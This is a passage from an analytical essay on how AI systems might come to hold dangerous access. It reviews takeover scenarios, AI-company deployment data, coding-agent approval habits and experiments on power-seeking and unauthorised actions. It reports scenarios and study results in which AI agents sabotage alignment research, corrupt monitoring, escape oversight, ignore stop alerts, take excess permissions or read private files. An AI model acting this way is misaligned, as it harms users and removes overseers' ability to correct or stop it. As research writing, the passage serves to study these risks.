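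Kalra and Boudreaux also describe a military AI that misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres in late 2025 and launches jamming drones. China responds, both sides mobilise AI-directed systems, and other countries in the region deploy autonomous defences with minimal oversight. Skirmishes become common because the systems interpret threats in incompatible ways. Nothing in the passage suggests that any system takes access it was not given. The first failure looks more like a mistake than the result of a misaligned goal, and people respond by giving AI systems more access. This partly reverses the usual order, in which a state of vulnerability precedes a catalyst, because much of the dangerous access comes after the first failure.

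### How access grows in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in much more detail. In its scenario, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. By September, a successor called Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work and handles its cybersecurity. Training has taught Agent-4 to succeed at tasks and to appear honest, but not to be honest where nobody can check.

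Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre. As long as it appears trustworthy, people will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of the next model, so escaping would risk a lot for little gain. A capable misaligned system may therefore prefer to let the human-led pathway continue, and an operator that watches only for security breaches would then see nothing wrong.

Researchers find that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it has been quietly sabotaging those tasks. A committee of company and government officials considers the evidence inconclusive and votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly for fear of losing the lead to China. The story branches at this vote. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that in the other ending, OpenBrain learns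 that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

After the vote, the AI contributes more to the vulnerability. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules. Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring and ensures the committee sees only evidence that encourages trust. The committee grants it more autonomy, and senior politicians and military leaders come to rely on its advice. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders agree to take people out of the loop.

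The officials grant each new authority intentionally, but they rely on evidence that the system has arranged, like the grid managers who read slanted reports. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion of the scenario said the misalignment becomes truly apparent only when the AIs have "been put in charge of everything".

Kokotajlo and colleagues identify December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The military deployment, the most alarming grant of access in the story, comes after that month and so is too late to be the decisive one. The system does not kill most of humanity until mid-2030. The decisive steps are the committee's vote and the autonomy that Agent-5 receives in the following weeks, when the economy is booming and almost everyone is pleased with the results.

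### Stories that begin with the system taking access

Two of the 12 scenarios clearly follow the AI-led pathway. In the theft story, which Shah and colleagues published in 2022, a system works as a programmer. It breaks into other computers, runs unauthorised copies of itself and steals billions of dollars, which it uses to bribe people into approving its code. In a 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen imagine a system that takes over the data centre where it is being trained, conceals this from its overseers and escapes. It later helps terrorists release biological weapons.

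People play a part in these stories too. The programming system in the first already has a job that involves writing code for others to approve, and it turns to bribery because it still needs that approval. But nobody has to decide that the system deserves more authority. It gains power through its skill at getting past barriers, whereas the systems in *AI 2027* gain it through people's trust. The system in both stories therefore has to be more capable at the outset than the one in the grid story, where the utilities have already handed over the controls.

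### What the sample can show

In five of the 12 scenarios, people provide the decisive access first. These are the three RAND scenarios, *AI 2027*, and the email assistant scenario, in which the assistant gains influence because people use it. Two scenarios begin with a system taking access. For the other five, the passages that Stix and colleagues reproduce describe the outcome but not how the system got its access. Carlsmith's passage, for example, only concerns extinction as a form of disempowerment.

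Five scenarios follow the human-led pathway and two follow the AI-led pathway. Three of the five come from one blog post, so the split is three to two when each work is counted once. The sample suggests that writers who explain how a system gained power often find it natural to start with people who wanted its help, and that in these scenarios the system usually extends its power afterwards. It does not support a claim that most experts expect one pathway.

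The tally also can't be used to judge how likely either pathway is. Writers choose events that make a story clear and memorable, and a break-in or an important vote is easier to narrate than many small changes to software settings. Precise details can make an invented event read like a factual report, but they add no evidence that it could happen. For example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario published by Marine Corps University, has an American AI take total control of US defence systems on 27 May 2030. A Chinese AI responds within 12 hours, and humanity is set back to the seventeenth century overnight.

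Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, acknowledged this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but argued that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. The *AI 2027* team held about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, which may have made the plot more coherent, but it is still conjecture.

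The group behind *AI 2027* thought at the time that 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But the dates by which its members thought AGI had an even chance of arriving were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. *AI 2027* also has one dominant American company, whereas by the start of 2026 the group had noticed several companies competing closely for the lead. Its later scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. This matters for the human-led pathway because a company with such close rivals has less time to investigate a warning.

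### What experts expect

Expert judgement does not currently supply the probabilities that scenarios lack, because experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is and cannot be sure how fast AI will progress. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that between now and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. *AI 2027* depends on this dramatic acceleration, which the grid and email stories do not require.

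Several recent publications consider a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the writer guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors rather than a single event. Boudreaux, who co-wrote the dramatic RAND scenarios, has since worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on a model of how AI could erode human agency over time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, and that the loss might even feel like a convenience.

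These are the opinions of two individuals and one institute, not a survey with a defined sample, and none of them gives a number for either pathway. A gradual loss of control is also not necessarily human-led, because a system could slowly accumulate unauthorised access. Still, if these opinions are right, the published scenarios probably underrepresent the human-led pathway, because a cost filter removes stories in which control is lost without a clear event. A survey could settle the matter only if it asked both how likely loss of control is and how the system would get its access, with separate answers for access people granted knowingly, access they granted after being misled, and access the system took.

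## How much access people now give AI systems

Deployment records provide better evidence than scenarios do about how readily people give AI systems access. Stix and colleagues name three settings where that access could matter most: AI research and development, the military, and critical infrastructure. AI companies have described the first in some detail because they use their own models to build the next ones.

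### AI research and development

Anthropic relies on its Claude models for a rapidly growing share of its own programming. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September.

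These figures measure code, not how many engineers use AI agents. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a popular post that misread the May figure as showing that four in five engineers had switched to agents. How much access a model that writes code has depends on who decides whether the code runs. If someone else must approve it, the model is in the same position as the grid agent that only drafts switching plans.

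Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action, along with isolated environments and automatic classifiers. But human review has become the bottleneck in the company's programming, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company therefore faces the same temptation to drop approvals as the grid managers.

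Writing code is also different from deciding what to work on. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The company distinguishes work on which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads by making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August (also reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any tendency to overrate or underrate AI's part would distort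 it.

Anthropic's staff also let Claude act on the company's systems. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer and on other systems it can access with the user's credentials. Inside the company, it runs commands by default without asking a person to approve each one, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automatic check screens the commands instead.

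Some of the commands that the check stopped suggest how extensive this access is. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs in progress. In another, an employee asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Unless another barrier would have stopped them, these sessions had enough authority to seriously damage the company's own work. Access can also grow in an emergency. The Next Web describes an engineer who gave Claude access to a computing cluster during an incident.

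Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) explains that this kind of access is more dangerous at an AI company than at most others, because a misaligned system that helps build its successors might pass its misalignment on to them. The map covers routes on which the system itself carries out every harmful step. Even these AI-led routes start from access that people gave, because the map assumes that the developer has already deployed the system for research.

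### How much faster research has become

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that accepts no payment for its evaluations, studied Anthropic's progress from mid-August to late October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to a summary by Globaia. The summary also says METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI.

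Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a more modest estimate from Anthropic itself in August. The company said AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict. If the pace of research doubled and AI accounted for four-fifths of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original, so AI would be making the work about 1.7 times as fast.

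METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Most of the speedup came from helping researchers. That fits Anthropic's figures, in which Claude writes nearly all the code but leads only about a quarter of the research. People therefore have many chances to notice a problem, provided they still read what the model produces.

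### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's risk report considers what could go wrong if its models were misaligned in high-stakes settings, including its own offices. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. More of the reassurance therefore comes from the catalyst, severe misalignment, being unlikely than from limits on access. The company lists as a limitation of the assessment that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

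In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic may therefore have misjudged how far its models had advanced.

The assessments also depend heavily on what the company allows outsiders to see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it requested no redactions. METR had much better access for its study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but had to omit most of the evidence that its researchers had found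 most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot tell how much METR's conclusions depend on judgement.

Most companies disclose even less than this about comparable questions. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI developers rarely share data on how their models improve during training. Anthropic's figures may therefore be a poor guide to other companies, which could give their systems more access or less.

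### The military

Stix and colleagues expected economic and strategic incentives to bring AI into defence work that had previously been too complex or costly for it. In July 2025, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had already announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop AI agents for its missions.

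A spending limit is weak evidence of what a system is permitted to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more detail about uses in a public statement in February 2026. He wrote that the department and other national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. These uses require very different access. A model that summarises intelligence can influence a commander's decision but has no authority to carry it out. An agent in a cyber operation might run commands on real networks, and it is unclear from the word "operations" whether a person approves each command.

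In the same statement, Amodei refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. A supplier can therefore refuse uses that a powerful customer wants. But the refusal covers only that supplier's models, and the department had contracts with three of its competitors. Whether the refusal slows the human-led pathway depends on what those companies allow.

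### Critical infrastructure

In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined agencies' AI risk assessments for the country's critical infrastructure sectors. All of the assessments identified uses of AI, but none combined how much harm an event would do with how likely it was. Without that, no agency had fully matched its safeguards to the risks.

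Nobody can knowingly accept a risk of a certain size before someone has estimated it. An operator that relied on these assessments might therefore have believed that it was making a considered trade-off when the government had not yet estimated the risk. The gap does not prove that the agencies underestimated anything, because a missing probability could have turned out to be low. The assessments also covered AI in general, including narrow forecasting and monitoring software that could never extend its own access.

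In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several other countries gave operators more direct warnings. They published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as the flow of power or water. The agencies advised operators not to rely on large language models for safety decisions and to keep people able to oversee and override the systems. An operator that followed this advice could use AI to forecast demand but would not let a language model decide when to cut off supply to a district.

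The guidance is evidence of what the agencies fear, and perhaps of what some operators were considering, but it does not measure how many operators have given AI systems control over equipment. A count of companies that "use AI" would not help much either, because it would count a chatbot that answers billing questions the same as an agent that can open a circuit breaker.

### How often people let agents act without approval

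Coding agents are useful for studying how people's caution changes, because the software can record every approval. They are also spreading quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' approval habits changed with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeded 40% by their 750th session. The length of time agents worked on their own rose smoothly and did not jump when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic interprets this as users steadily coming to trust the agent more.

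Other explanations are possible. People who find the agent unreliable may stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users may be those who trusted it most from the start. Anthropic points out that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. This can be an efficient way to catch bugs, but it doesn't help against an irreversible harmful action that takes only a second.

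By August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are routine and safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They evidently use judgement when a decision seems to deserve it, and use much less of it on single commands.

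Many users had stopped making those decisions altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. About half of those who used the tool from a command line had written their own rules for what it could do without asking. Many of these rules allowed it to run any code in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost everything, even though the rule names only one program.

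On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Enterprise customers temporarily kept the old default so that their administrators could review the change. In October the company announced that it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps. Users can change the setting, but those who never chose one now have an agent that does not ask before each step. People at Anthropic thus gave many users' systems a permission that the users had not necessarily chosen.

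### Whether fewer approvals mean more danger

Anthropic's tests suggest that approvals were doing little good, so these changes may not be a move down the human-led pathway. The company hired 1,053 paid testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The check alone missed 116 commands, and 110 of those would still have got through if the tester's approval had also been required.

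Results from real use were similar. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The people who chose the automatic check may have differed from the rest in skill or type of work, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

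The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about what happened to the files. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The experiment compared the check with an average person who clicks through requests. For a power station or a model developer, a trained reviewer with time to think is a more relevant comparison. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

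For loss of control, what matters is whether the check would stop a misaligned system that was trying to get past it. Apollo Research tested this in part by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not the error rate in ordinary use. But the same check reviews commands for a very large number of people, so it has the same weaknesses everywhere. A careless engineer endangers one company's systems, whereas an AI system that found a reliable gap in the check could use it wherever the check was the last barrier.

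### Whether people know the risk they accept

The usage data best fit one of Apollo Research's three reasons why people widen access, which is that they are willing to trade safety for usefulness. Anthropic reports that business customers who used the automatic check completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Before Gusto adopted the check, engineers there who were tired of approving commands had been moving towards switching off permission checks entirely. The main alternative before the check existed was to run the agent in an isolated environment, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as safe but laborious to maintain.

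Some of these people must have known they were taking a risk, because the command-line option that turns off all permission requests has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. But the log cannot establish what any particular user believed. It would record the same setting for a programmer who used the option on an isolated machine, where the agent could harm nothing of value, and for one who copied the command from a colleague without considering what it does.

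The broad rules about programming languages are better evidence of mistaken assumptions, because they grant much more than they appear to. Some of these users, too, probably understood what they had permitted and wanted the convenience. To separate error from choice, researchers would have to ask people what they thought the agent could do before showing them what it could actually do. A large study of delegation has the same limitation. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations in the study involved people handing over consequential tasks. A task can be consequential for the person who delegates it without being part of a high-stakes setting, and the share does not measure how carefully people weighed the consequences.

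Competitive pressure is easier to see in public, because companies explain their decisions. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the organisers of a critical statement by the Center for AI Safety criticised it for this that November. By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But it made a pause conditional on several developers stopping together, according to State of AI. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The data METR was collecting at the time showed that Anthropic was speeding up.

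Anthropic's position looks very much like that of the grid manager who understands the danger but expects a replacement to delegate more. The company has described the risk at length, so ignorance is not a plausible explanation. It says that if AI research were fully automated, rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lost control. But its conduct is also consistent with ordinary commercial ambition. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. A company that wants to grow has reason to say that its rivals forced it to. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe what it would have done without rivals.

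The decision about pausing also concerned capability more than access. A pause would have delayed stronger models but left existing systems' permissions in place. The decision still matters for the human-led pathway because stronger models can inherit old permissions, as in the grid example.

### Why access may grow more slowly than capability

Most workplaces have changed much more slowly than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. The larger figure includes people who only ask a chatbot to improve an email a few times a year, so the share who let an agent act on important systems must be much smaller.

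Even heavy users have kept some control. In an earlier survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but that most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. The company concluded in its February study of agents that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. This is reassuring about the pace of delegation, but a model that can handle a long task can still fail badly on rare occasions. An operator that gave an agent as much freedom as its usual performance justified would have no safety margin for these failures.

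In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a general explanation for slow adoption. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than capability will. In one of their examples, AI might greatly accelerate drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which likens AI to electricity or the internet.

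On this view, the power grid would not enter a state of vulnerability as soon as capable models appeared. Before an agent could switch lines across a region, the operator would have to rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulator, and probably its insurers too. Someone could object at each step. The delay could also give early users time to discover faults while the agent still had little authority.

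Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical that AI is close to automating AI research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a widening gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's findings are compatible with this, since its estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks. A company could still make its models much more capable by automating only the parts of research that are easy to check, particularly if people supplied the ideas.

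The argument about organisations is weakest for the AI companies themselves. The same company develops the model, decides how to use it and writes most of the rules for its own staff. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to over 90% in less than two years, and Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval first. The new default in Claude Code arrived in an update, so its users did not have to reorganise anything. A state of vulnerability could arise in AI research while hospitals and utilities are still debating pilot projects.

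Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some obstacles to progress. They give resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, as an example, and they want institutions to find faster ways of testing drugs. Reforms like these would deliver benefits sooner and also remove some of the delay that now limits AI systems' access. They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, to become central to managing AI risks.

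## Experiments on AI systems and on the people overseeing them

Usage logs record what people let AI systems do, but they seldom show why people allowed it or what a system would take if it had the chance. Experiments can help answer both questions because researchers can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Experiments on AI systems mainly provide evidence about the AI-led pathway, while experiments on the people who check or approve the systems' work mainly provide evidence about the human-led one.

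### Whether AI models seek power while they work

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, measured how often AI models gather power their task does not require. In the July 2026 study, seven models each ran a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. A model worked through ten maintenance jobs in one long conversation, with up to 25 steps per job, and was supposed to use only the access each job needed. One job was to create a user account that could only read certain files, and a model that also gave itself full administrator rights would count as seeking power. So would one that hoarded resources, made itself hard to stop or hid what it had done.

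Azarm and colleagues varied two parts of the instructions. In some runs they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some they told it that people would review its work for shortcuts. The four conditions were the termination warning alone, the review notice alone, both, and neither. They ran every model ten times in each condition, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

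An AI judge flagged 51 of these jobs, or 1.8%, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Corrected for false alarms, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the estimated total, but some of its cases look more like confusion than power-seeking. It could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without instructions, guessing what the job required. Azarm and colleagues say its rate would have been lower if they had counted such hallucinations separately. The distinction matters more for judging a system's motive than its access, since a system that takes access by mistake still has it.

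The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 7 of 700 jobs under the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither addition. These numbers are too small to read much into the difference, though one would expect the opposite from a model trying to preserve itself. The threat did change how Claude Opus 4.6 worked. When its pass rate was below 70%, it often went back to repair earlier jobs and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination.

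The headline rates omit a more worrying result. Partway through, the researchers sent models a security alert, with a valid code, telling them to abandon the job. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus took the alerts for attempted fraud because they arrived as user messages instead of through the channel reserved for the system's operators, which the researchers could not use mid-conversation with Claude models. This suspicion had some basis, since an agent that obeyed anyone who typed "stop" would be easy to sabotage, but a person who has to halt an agent in a hurry may also use the wrong channel. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, although their own definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. Including the refusals would have made the rates for some models many times higher.

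### How much a low rate proves

Grok 4 Fast did not seek power in any of its 400 jobs, but its true rate of power-seeking could still be as high as 0.75%. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, and assumes the jobs were independent. The model also gave up on hard jobs after four or five steps and completed at most 43% of its jobs in any condition. Across all the models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of jobs that took five or fewer. Gemini's confusion may explain part of this difference, but a more persistent successor to Grok 4 Fast could behave quite differently.

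Even if an agent has only a 1% chance of seeking power on each job, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent jobs. Most of these episodes would probably be trivial. A state of vulnerability depends on the most dangerous access that a system obtains and keeps, and an average over routine jobs is a poor measure of that.

Some of the study's methods probably lowered the estimate. The researchers tuned the judge to ignore needless use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. They rechecked only a sample of the 2,749 jobs that the judge had passed, found no problems, and assumed the rest were fine. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models being tested. All seven models date from early 2026 or before, and ten short jobs are a poor test of how an agent might accumulate access over days or weeks.

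### Going beyond what the user asked

Agents overstep ordinary instructions much more often than they seek power. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. They built 286 test tasks from these cases and listed in advance which actions would be unauthorised in each task. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. The models took at least one of the unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. In one run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, and the agent searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file.

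The figure of one in five overstates how often agents grab power in their work. Many of the unauthorised actions were minor, and over a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. Zhang and colleagues also based their tasks on cases where agents had already gone wrong, so the tasks are more tempting than ordinary work. They left every forbidden action technically possible because they were measuring how well agents respect a limit that only the agent's own compliance enforces.

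Making the models reason for longer barely changed how often they overstepped their limits (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions for them to find (17.6%). An operator who defended only against attackers would therefore miss the more common cause of overstepping.

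In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the software around a model affects whether it oversteps its task. They gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agents did anything out of scope, such as deleting the only copy of a set of passwords. In roughly 7,500 runs, the rate of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the product and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. This caution did not obviously reduce the amount of work finished, since OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%.

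People decide whether to use a product that stops and asks. If that decision can cause a 25-fold change in how often a model exceeds its instructions, the rate depends on more than the model, and an experiment that seems to concern only the AI-led pathway is partly measuring the human-led one. The exact factor is uncertain because Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out. When a person rechecked 50 of their verdicts, about a quarter of the alleged violations were false alarms.

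The wording of a test also affects its results. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the instructions stated what the agent was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised one model's rate from 0% to 17.1%. The effect was much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points, across the larger and more varied set of tasks. Still, a test that states the limits mostly measures whether an agent can follow explicit instructions. The instructions in *SysAdmin* stated the models' permissions explicitly, which may be one reason its rates are so low.

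Real agents often have to work out such limits without the information they need. *SudoBench* (2026) audited four open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. All four check who sent a message only to decide whether it should reach the agent. They do not pass on the sender's identity in a form the model can use to judge whether the sender may give it orders, so the model has to make every such decision alone. If an agent on one of these systems obeys a stranger, the system's designers are at least as much at fault as the model.

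### How strong the evidence on AI systems is

*SysAdmin* and the two studies of overstepping came too late for the most systematic review of this kind of evidence. Risto Uuk and colleagues searched for experiments up to August 2025 and selected 19 for *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They first drew up a list of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control:

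- agency, or the ability to plan and act autonomously
- autonomous replication
- learning a goal other than the intended one
- persuasion
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how developers score a system
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its circumstances
- strategic deception

They judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

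Three of the reviewers graded each study separately for each property it tested. They asked whether the experiment measured what it claimed to (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity), and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory (external validity). They graded each kind of validity "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided when they disagreed. Under fixed rules, a study with any "insufficient" grade was labelled "speculative". A study with mostly "caution" grades was labelled "weakly plausible" if it found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. With mostly "reasonable" grades, it was labelled "highly plausible" if it found the property and "highly implausible" if it did not.

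Further rules combined the studies of each property into an overall rating. Two experiments tested whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running. One produced some supporting evidence, and in the other, current models fell short. Each experiment received a "weak" label, and because their results pointed in opposite directions, the property was rated "speculative". Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible".

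These grades cannot be converted into odds. The grading rules do not account for the size of an effect, so a flawless experiment that found deception in one run out of ten thousand would earn a high grade, while a sloppy one that found it in half of all runs would earn a low grade. Uuk and colleagues also do not calculate a grade for loss of control itself. Nobody knows how the eight properties combine, or whether having all of them would be enough, so the overall verdict only describes the state of the evidence across the list. It does not mean that loss of control is unlikely or establish that the danger is real.

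The verdict also depends on how strict the reviewers were. They worked out that a harsher reviewer would have rated six of the eight properties "speculative", while a more lenient one would have rated agency and strategic deception "highly plausible". Situational awareness could be rated either way. Strategic deception held up best, supported by seven assessments, although most of those experiments prompted or strongly guided the models to deceive.

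No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity. Better research could raise these grades, but there may be a limit to how realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities can be. A fully realistic test of whether a system can escape and survive would require researchers to let one try, which no responsible laboratory would do. The best evidence available before a disaster may therefore always look weak by this standard.

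The review is also limited in scope. The newest systems in it date from mid-2025, and newer agents can work alone for much longer. The reviewers favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. They acknowledge that this should have pushed the verdict towards greater plausibility, so a less selective sample might have supported an even weaker verdict than "weakly plausible". They also left out passive loss of control, so their verdict has no bearing on how likely people are to give away too much access, a question that requires studies of people.

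### Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, was a problem long before AI agents. Researchers had found that reliable automation makes operators monitor it less and leaves them less able to step in when it fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect among people who use coding agents.

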